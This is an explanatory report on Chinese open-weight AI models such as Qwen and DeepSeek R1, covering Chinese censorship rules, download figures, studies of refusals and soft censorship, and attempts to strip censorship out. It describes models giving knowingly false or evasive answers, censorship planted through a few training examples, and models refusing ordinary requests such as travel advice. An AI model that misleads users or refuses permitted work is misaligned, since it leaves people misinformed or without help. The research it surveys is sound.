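# Chinese open-weight AI models and the export of Communist Party censorship

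## The argument, the Chinese rules behind it and the spread of Qwen

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The download contains the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds to text. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese open-weight models have been the most downloaded in the world. Among their developers, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba is far ahead with its Qwen family, and the start-up DeepSeek is probably the best known.

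Many US officials and analysts argue that Chinese open-weight AI models carry the censorship of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) abroad and make their users dependent on Chinese technology. House committees addressed the matter in a joint report in November 2026. The argument rests partly on published law and counts that anyone can check, and partly on inference.

### What travels with a downloaded model

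Most people use a language model as a hosted service, through its developer's app, website or programming interface. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can add filters that block a question or remove an answer from the screen. An open-weight model can instead run on a rented server or a good laptop, without those filters and without its developer learning what anyone asks it. It still keeps whatever training has put into its weights.

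Developers of open models usually release only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users therefore can't check which texts the developers left out.

Many users modify the models they download. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on new examples, such as a bank's past correspondence with customers, at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Some developers edit the weights directly. All three methods produce derivative models, and customers using a service bot built on one may see no sign of its origin.

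Censorship in a model can be hard or soft. Under hard censorship, the model refuses to answer or gives no answer. Under soft censorship, it answers but leaves out key facts, changes the subject or repeats the official Chinese position. A refusal is obvious, but a reader who doesn't already know the subject may well not notice soft censorship.

### The chain

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

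1. Chinese law makes AI developers suppress political content.
2. Developers do this partly in training, so the suppression sits in the weights.
3. It survives in what other people build from those weights.
4. People and companies around the world adopt the models in large numbers.
5. What users read therefore shifts towards the Party's positions, and China gains leverage over those who rely on its technology.

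The last step combines a worry about information, which depends on every earlier step, with a worry about leverage, which depends only on wide adoption. The worry about leverage would apply equally to a Chinese model with no censorship.

*Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, published in December 2024 by the American Edge Project, is an early statement of the argument. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta funded the advocacy group. Meta makes Llama, which was Qwen's main rival among open-weight models when the paper appeared. The paper calls China's free models a "Trojan horse" for CCP values. It describes a strategy of giving models away, or selling access cheaply, in price-sensitive markets until Chinese systems are built into finance, manufacturing and communications, and it compares this to Huawei's rise in 5G networks.

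For evidence, the group asked three Chinese and three American models about topics such as Tiananmen Square, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large twice declined to answer when asked what happened at Tiananmen in 1989, then wrote that nobody had died. The American models answered in detail.

Some of these results are weak evidence about the weights, though. Qwen2 deleted the user's prompts and returned error messages. ChatGLM-4, from the Beijing company Zhipu, began to acknowledge abuses in Xinjiang, and then its text disappeared. Erasing words already on a screen takes software around the model, which a person who downloads the model doesn't get. Hunyuan's fluent denial is better evidence for the argument, because a model has to produce such a sentence itself. Qwen2 also listed six ways China helps other countries tighten control when the group asked about China's part in spreading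 authoritarian government.

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a version of the argument that is more careful about mechanism. Remler (2026) separates the Party's direct use of AI from the effects of its spread alone. He argues that widespread adoption embeds Party ideology in foreign systems and creates dependencies that give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". He points out that language models encode the values in their training data, and that Chinese military commentators had the same worry about Western models in 2023.

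Remler also relies on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work. A company that hosts a service can change it or hand over its records at any time, but the state would have had to act before the release to affect weights that are already on somebody else's server.

### The Interim Measures

The main legal text is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies issued it, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It took effect on August 15, 2023.

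Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of civic and political virtues. It bans content inciting subversion or separatism, endangering national security, undermining social stability or "harming the nation's image". The last phrase is broad enough to cover a good deal of accurate history.

Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This is narrower than the April 2023 draft, which would have required an assessment from every provider that served the public (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot with a large audience still seems to fall within the final text.

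The first difficulty for the argument is Article 2, which limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that only posted weights for foreigners to download would not be bound by the requirement to uphold socialist values.

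Alibaba and DeepSeek do serve the mainland public, however, and this is the main reason to expect the restrictions in the models they export. A company that must build a compliant model for the home market has little reason to pay for a second one without the political training, and some reason to fear the consequences of publishing it. Article 14 is a further reason to expect the restrictions, because it requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it and make corrections by measures such as further training of the model, which changes the weights.

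A national standard makes the link to the weights much more concrete. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) applies to generative AI services and supports the filing process. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are both on its list of drafting organisations. It reaches into a model at three stages:

- **Before training.** Providers must sample each data source and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must then filter everything that remains.
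- **During training.** The safety of the output must be one of the main measures of quality. The standard suggests a bank of risky test questions and "safety fine-tuning" on specially labelled examples.
- **After training.** At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed types of risk.

The test after training matters most here, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore can't meet the requirement by adding filters to an unrestricted model. Nor can it have the model refuse every delicate question, because the standard requires refusals only for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answers to all others. A developer under both rules has a motive to teach its model an acceptable answer, which on political topics means soft censorship. Filtering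 the training data has a different effect. If a model never saw an account of an event, it has no information about that event to recall or withhold.

This argument still rests on incentives. The standard took effect only in November 2025, months after the release of DeepSeek R1, although it grew out of a technical document the same standards committee published in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. None of these texts requires a company to publish abroad the same weights it uses at home, so only tests of the downloaded models can show what they contain.

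### How far Qwen has spread

The evidence for adoption is much firmer, although the best-known number is not directly comparable with those for Qwen's rivals. In August 2026 news outlets reported that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The 3 billion is Alibaba's own figure and, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), is cumulative and covers all platforms. The Google and Meta numbers come from Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish and fetch open models, and cover only that site from January to July 2026. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads over the same period.

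The press mixed these up. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said all 3 billion downloads came in the previous six months. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credited the figure to Hugging Face. On the like-for-like count, Qwen had about five times Google's downloads and nine times Meta's.

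*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a narrower count. It tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models and leaves out other kinds, such as the small models that search engines use to compare texts.

| Who counted | What | Period | Qwen | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, via eWeek | All platforms | Cumulative, to August 2026 | Over 3 billion | – |
| Hugging Face, via eWeek | Its own site | January–July 2026 | 2.045 billion | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million |
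| Lambert and Brand | Main language models on Hugging Face | November 2023–March 2026 | 942 million | Llama 476 million |

Counts of Qwen's derivative models also differ. Alibaba says there are more than 300,000, while Hugging Face found 151,448 on its site in August, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to a passage of Hugging Face's report quoted by Constellation Research. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that cites Hugging Face's next survey. This increase is about what one would expect from the daily rate.

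Still, downloads are a weak measure of influence. Hugging Face records one whenever a program requests a model's files, so automated software tests that fetch the same small model every night add to the total. Lambert and Brand note that downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to answer millions of customers is counted once. The figures also exclude use through a programming interface.

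According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), models with more than 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) accounted for only 3 percent of measured downloads in 2026. A single small model for comparing texts, several years old, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months. People don't use a model like that to ask about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Small models also drive Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of six competing companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. It is unknown how many of Qwen's 2 billion downloads led to a person reading an answer about politics or history, and it could be a tiny share.

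Data on actual use point in the same direction. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of tokens among the leading open models there rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi led that traffic in January 2026, so the shift is to Chinese models generally more than to Qwen.

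### The dispute over lock-in

Those who expect Qwen to stay popular point first to developers' habits. Hugging Face's August report describes Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to fine-tune. TheCUBE Research describes a cycle in which Qwen's wide range of model sizes attracts developers, whose tools and derivatives make Qwen easier for the next person to use. By February 2026, 69 percent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked descended from Qwen, up from 1 percent two years earlier.

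Stricter licences could tighten the hold later. Of 178 larger Chinese models that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59 percent used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent used the MIT licence, both of which allow almost any commercial use. Some recent large releases carry stricter terms, and a company that has built its products around one family of models might have to accept them. But anyone who has a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 can keep using it on those terms, because a new licence applies only to new releases.

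The Chinese state also supports the industry. Remler cites the AI Plus initiative of 2025, which promotes AI adoption across the economy, and the Digital Silk Road, which takes Chinese technology to overseas markets. These programs show that Beijing wants the models to spread, but not that it told Alibaba to give Qwen away. Alibaba has a commercial motive for doing so, since free models bring customers to its paid cloud service.

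Models, however, are easy to replace. An application typically calls its model by name, and many providers accept requests in the same format, so a developer can often swap Qwen for a competitor by changing a line of code. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen has more to do, because it must repeat the fine-tuning on the new model and test everything again. Even that is far less work than removing Huawei's equipment from thousands of telephone masts, so the comparison with 5G seems weak.

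The short history of open models is also evidence against lock-in. European models, almost all from the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4 percent two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. Llama had established tools, many derivatives and developers who were used to it, but Qwen displaced it within about a year. Chinese models also do not lead in every class. After adjusting for size and time since release, Lambert and Brand found unusually strong uptake for large models from OpenAI and Nvidia, while uptake of DeepSeek V3.2 was well below the norm for its class.

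Nathan Lambert reported in May 2025, in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, that many Western companies won't use Chinese models, even on their own servers, where nothing can leak back to China. The companies feared the indirect influence of Chinese values on the models' outputs, or hidden flaws in the code the models write. No developer can prove such fears groundless without the training data. Lambert called his evidence hearsay, and he was then working on OLMo, an American open model that stood to gain from the reluctance. His evidence is also old. In the summer of 2026, according to Zhang, nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups wrote to the US government to oppose limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that smaller companies, at least, are less reluctant.

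Dependence is most plausible where Alibaba hosts the model. The company sells Qwen through its cloud to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, and it can raise their prices, add a filter or close their accounts. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own machines would keep a working model whatever Beijing decided, though it might have to look elsewhere for the next version.

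## DeepSeek R1 and its successors: what tests of their answers found

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek's app showed this working to users. Journalists and users soon found that the app would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or explain why people compare Xi Jinping to Winnie-the-Pooh. A refusal on the app could come from the model's weights or from filters DeepSeek had put around the model.

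### The app and the weights

According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, R1 would begin reasoning through a sensitive question on the screen, apparently heading towards an accurate answer. Then the text stopped, all the reasoning disappeared, and the user saw a message that the model couldn't answer. ChinaFile describes this as the model realising partway through that it was about to break its rules. A filter is the more likely explanation, as it was for the ChatGLM-4 answer that disappeared in the American Edge Project's tests.

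*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, documents such filters. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to the websites of five Chinese chatbots and recorded the data passing between the browser and the company's servers. DeepSeek's site, which they tested with its V3 model instead of R1, blocked 28 of the 80 English questions at least once in five attempts. Sometimes it blocked the question before the model had written anything. More often it withdrew the answer after the model had started writing, and by then most of the text had usually reached the user's computer.

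DeepSeek's filter often removed answers to the test question "Who is the leader of China?", probably because they contained Xi Jinping's name. In one recorded case, Alibaba's site also removed Qwen's correct answer and showed the user only a security warning. Anyone testing only the website would therefore have overestimated the censorship in the model's weights.

Running R1 on another computer removes these filters, but much of the censorship remains. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the released weights in *R1dacted*. In their example of hard censorship, they asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It left its reasoning blank and apologised that it could not answer, as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses".

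They also asked for the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement. R1 again skipped its reasoning, but this time it produced a fluent paragraph. It called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party, but it named no event, date or person in the movement. This is soft censorship, though the slogans make it fairly easy to spot. ChinaFile reports a less obvious case, in which DeepSeek stated that the United States has acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan, when Washington has acknowledged only that Beijing claims it.

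### What R1's weights contain

Naseh and colleagues wanted a large set of questions that R1 censors and other models answer. They drew their topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, asked R1 the rest, and kept only those it censored. This left 10,030 English prompts.

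The researchers included only prompts that R1 censored, so the total of 10,030 does not show how often R1 censors its answers. The prompts are more useful for showing what form the censorship takes. R1 refused 2.7 percent of them and gave a stock answer favourable to China to the other 97.3 percent, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

To better estimate how often R1 censors, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics. It was most open about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, but still censored two thirds of those answers. But the researchers found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate banned articles. Direct questions seem to trigger the censorship, which suggests that DeepSeek trained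 R1 on how to answer them rather than making whole subjects off limits.

R1's distilled versions censored much less. These are six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. On the same 10,030 prompts, each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of its answers, or roughly 15 to 30, probably because the examples contained little about Chinese politics. Naseh and colleagues then tried to pass the censorship on deliberately. They added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Distillation can evidently pass on censorship with very few examples, but only if the training data includes some.

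Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, clearly refused just 13 of the 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. This count may understate its censorship somewhat, because it leaves out soft censorship and the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1. The same model was significantly stricter on Alibaba's website. So, at least in early 2025, a company subject to the Interim Measures could publish the weights of a model that rarely refused and leave much of the blocking to its hosted service.

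### Why the refusal rates differ

Two other studies queried DeepSeek in Chinese through a programming interface but got very different refusal rates. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), an audit from the University of Southern California, asked R1 to "please comment on this social issue in China" for each of 646 topics taken from China Digital Times. Twelve topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, or 11.1 percent, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with the 20 harmless topics used for comparison.

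The keyword test is crude, since an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words in the question. Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective", and more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are frequent in the Party newspaper People's Daily. The missing words may be a sign of censorship, but "innovation" is common in Chinese business reports, and two different models would not write identical answers even without censorship.

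In a 2026 PNAS Nexus paper, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent. The American models refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

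| Test | Access to DeepSeek | Language | Questions | Refused or blank | Other censorship or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Released weights | English | 10,030, all chosen because R1 censored them | 2.7% | 97.3% stock answers |
| Qiu and colleagues | Programming interface | Chinese | 646 invitations to comment | 1.9% | 11.1% without the topic's keywords |
| Pan and Xu | Programming interface | Chinese | 145 political questions | About 36% | About 22% completely inaccurate |

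Most of the gap between 1.9 and 36 percent probably comes from differences in the questions. Pan and Xu took theirs from protests censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Many concern dissidents, and a correct answer has to include specific facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. The Southern California list is much broader, with over a hundred topics on the pandemic and public health, and others on education, culture and technology. A model can also answer in generalities when it is asked to comment.

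The two teams also defined refusals differently. Pan and Xu included short apologies, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, so a polite refusal that didn't repeat the topic would have been one of their 72 irrelevant answers.

The language of the prompt also matters, although it can't explain a gap between two studies conducted in Chinese. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. How people access the model has a smaller effect. Four of the Southern California refusals were errors reading "Content Exists Risk". DeepSeek's interface returned these instead of an answer from the model, so someone running the weights at home would not see them.

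Qiu and colleagues suggest that they found much less censorship than Naseh's team did in *R1dacted* because that paper tested distilled models with stricter moderation. This is a misreading, because the distilled models in *R1dacted* hardly censored anything.

### Whether Chinese rules are the cause

Pan and Xu checked whether something other than government rules, such as the training data, could explain their results. Chinese text online has been censored for decades, and a model that learned from it might repeat the gaps without anyone at the company intending it. They therefore asked the same questions in English, where such gaps should matter less. Refusals fell, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

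The gap in refusals was far smaller on the 30 of 145 questions about topics that the Chinese search engine Baidu covers openly. If the Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or made for different customers, they should also have done badly on these milder subjects. The timing is also consistent with an effect of the Interim Measures, since ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study that predated them, refused only 10 percent of the time.

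Pan and Xu's study is observational and covers a small number of models, and they say it does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM's university origins could also explain why it refused less. Training data is harder to rule out as a cause of wrong answers than of refusals. A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may have been trained to hide who he was, or its training data may not have mentioned him. An apology in place of an answer is more likely to be something the developer trained the model to give.

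### The newer models

DeepSeek's next version of R1, released in May 2025, was the company's most tightly controlled model up to then, according to data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai cited by the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media. The model regularly answered sensitive questions with the government's standard phrases.

The most recent broad test found more varied results. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI in October, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Some Chinese models were openly critical. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and called the violations "extensively documented". DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models seldom did, and more often endorsed the official position.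 Checking only for refusals could now wrongly suggest that most Chinese models are free of censorship.

Ozerov's measure is a broad one. An answer leans pro-China if it agrees with an official position, describes the government positively or sides with state authority, so some accurate answers will count as well. The lean also changes with the circumstances:

- **Language.** Most models, American ones included, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger for the Chinese models.
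- **Stated location.** Telling a model that it was running inside a company in the United States generally reduced the lean. Some models became more favourable when the stated location was mainland China.
- **Type of task.** Chinese models leaned less towards China when they ran inside software for coding agents. In routine tasks, on the other hand, some models inserted wording which implied that Taiwan belongs to China, and OpenAI's newest image model was one of them.

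A Western company using a Chinese model in English will therefore probably see less of the official line than a user in China. Taiwan may be the exception. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max failed all ten in both languages. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, which Ko suspects is deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners.

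That seems a lot to build on four questions. The Chinese prompts were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the model to answer as if to a Taiwanese reader. Ko is also a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects a Taiwanese position. A model must acknowledge the island's sovereignty to pass, and any answer containing the phrase "One China principle" fails. France's Mistral Large 3 passed only four questions in Chinese and three in English. The zeros for R1 and Qwen3 Max are still striking, although some of Qwen's came from server errors.

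Refusals remain common on chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026) audited chatbots in August for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Their report, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to answer, which leaves a false claim uncorrected but does not repeat it. Filters on the hosted services may explain why NewsGuard saw so many more refusals than Ozerov did.

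### Bias in Western models

Defenders of Chinese models often reply that Western models are biased and restricted too. There is good evidence for this, and some of it concerns China. In a 2026 Nature paper, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete distinctive phrases from this material, so they had probably been trained on it.

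The researchers further trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 state-scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese answer more favourable 75 percent of the time.

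Beijing did not have to give an American company an order for any of this to happen. The researchers concede that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and that each of their results has other possible explanations. But in *Model Audit*, an update on the project's website, all nine of the newer models they tested were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

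American models can also refuse political requests. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate...* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, mostly American, which researchers ran from Australia. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so American companies have a choice about whether their models refuse them.

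Models still differ widely in how strongly they favour China. The update by Waight and colleagues found only a modest gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. It described China's political system in the Party's phrase, "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models within the same language, found that V4 Pro's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China were about 40 times the average model's. AI models judged the answers, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages.

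Yaqiu Wang, an expert on free speech in China and a fellow at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that comparing Chinese and American restrictions on AI models is a "false equivalence". She argues that American companies restrict their models mostly for safety and that the public can, at least in principle, contest their decisions, whereas the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal. This is a strong argument about accountability, but it matters less to someone reading a one-sided answer, who is equally misinformed whether the bias came from a regulator, a cautious company or training data full of state newspapers.

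Wang also warns that political censorship can make a model less reliable on nonpolitical subjects, though the evidence so far is slight. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao. In the experiment with censored Taiwan answers, the altered models scored about as well as before on mathematics and science tests but skipped their reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

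## Modified versions: whether the censorship can be removed

The most common reply to these findings is that anyone who has a model's weights can change them. If doing so reliably removes the censorship, what other people build from a Chinese model need not be censored, and the third step of the argument fails.

Developers tried to remove the censorship well before DeepSeek became famous. In June 2024 Leonard Lin tested several Dolphin models, fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2, and found that they "don't seem to suffer from significant (any?) Chinese RL issues" (quoted in Willison 2024). RL is reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which developers reward the answers they want.

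### Whether the model still knows the facts

In October 2026 CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". If this were literally true, a developer would have to teach the model the history again, not just remove a restriction. But a developer can also leave the facts in and train the model, at a late stage, to avoid or distort them. Further training can then weaken that tendency.

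Several Chinese models still contain the facts they censor. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about 12 sensitive topics, using a list of more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Each question was asked ten times, and the models often replied with falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly. Over the ten attempts, the smaller model produced 26 percent of the facts. After it was trained on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, it produced 73 percent. It can't have learned those facts from the new examples, so they must already have been in the model.

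The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers told a model that its own answer came from another model, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as an uncensored American model did. With larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B and a later version of R1, changing the prompt made the answers much more truthful without any change to the weights.

No method removed every false answer, though. The researchers had also favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results are weak evidence about subjects on which a model is never right, where it may lack the facts altogether.

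In a side result from the same study, training Qwen on an ordinary set of chat examples made its answers about China more truthful, but training it on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. A company that fine-tunes Qwen with no thought of politics, such as a bank, might therefore weaken the censorship by accident, or strengthen it if a Chinese model wrote the training examples.

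### R1 1776

The best-known uncensored version is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025, within weeks of R1. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Party censors, and Perplexity built a classifier, a program that recognises questions on those topics in several languages. It then searched its own users' questions for matches, keeping only those from users who had given permission. This produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity gathered factual answers to the prompts and trained R1 further on both.

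Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to the model's page, human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive answers and "overly sanitized" ones, so the test covered some soft censorship as well as refusals. In an example from eWeek, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

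The censorship came back, however, when a smaller version of the model was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with less precision. Operators often do this because large models are expensive to run. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at 16 bits per weight with the same model at 8 bits. The study used software that got the model to name subjects it might avoid, then checked each one with ordinary requests. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive for the Party, none of which the uncompressed model refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model left its reasoning blank and gave an apology.

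One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had been serving the compressed model to customers through its API. Perplexity had run its own tests on the uncompressed model, and apparently did not know it was supplying a censored model as an uncensored one. It fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning shifts many weights only slightly, and rounding them can undo the shift. People who run models on laptops usually download compressed copies, so test results for the original release may not apply to the model they have. Rager and colleagues looked mainly at refusals, and their comparison doesn't show how much soft censorship either version contained.

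### Results from 2026

Instead of modifying a Chinese model, a developer can train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting the new model to inherit some of the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it did not. DeepSeek's answer included the claim that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the new model's answer described how the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers.

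CTGT tried only one teacher and one student, and it does not know why the censorship failed to carry over. One likely reason is that, as with R1's distilled versions, the training examples contained little about Chinese politics, since CTGT designed its student for financial reasoning. A student trained on a teacher's answers about history might inherit the censorship, as Naseh and colleagues showed with censored answers about Taiwan.

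*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes how two companies altered Qwen models directly in October 2026. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and tested it in Chinese on Pan and Xu's 145 political questions, 113 of which are sensitive. An AI judge marked the original model's answers to 98 of the sensitive questions as censored, compared with 4 after the edit. Hirundo gave Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, extra training meant to remove a particular behaviour. On Hirundo's own test of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 percent to 4.0 percent.

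All these companies have some interest in showing that the censorship can be removed or left behind:

| Company | Interest in the result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Supplies R1 1776 to customers | Rager and colleagues found the 70-billion-parameter version free of the refusals until compressed |
| CTGT | Sells distilled models to finance and other regulated industries, though none based on Chinese models | No known replication |
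| Interpretic AI | Publishes the modified model | None found by November 1, 2026 |
| Hirundo | Evaluates and repairs open-weight models for organisations | None found by November 1, 2026 |

Interpretic's result is the hardest to assess. The company has not said which model judged the answers or whether a person checked any of them, and it describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit". It also warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

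That warning may be important for Qwen3.8. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, the page for a hobbyist's modified version, reports a test with 18 questions about the Party. Training data that had brought the earlier Qwen3.6 to full marks raised Qwen3.8-27B only from 10 to 12 out of 18. The model kept failing on the Tiananmen crackdown, on Falun Gong and on Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader removed in 1989. Eighteen questions are very few, and the training may have been too light. But this result and Interpretic's could both be right if Qwen3.8 never learned some of the facts, which nobody seems to have tested. An edit could then stop it refusing without making it accurate.

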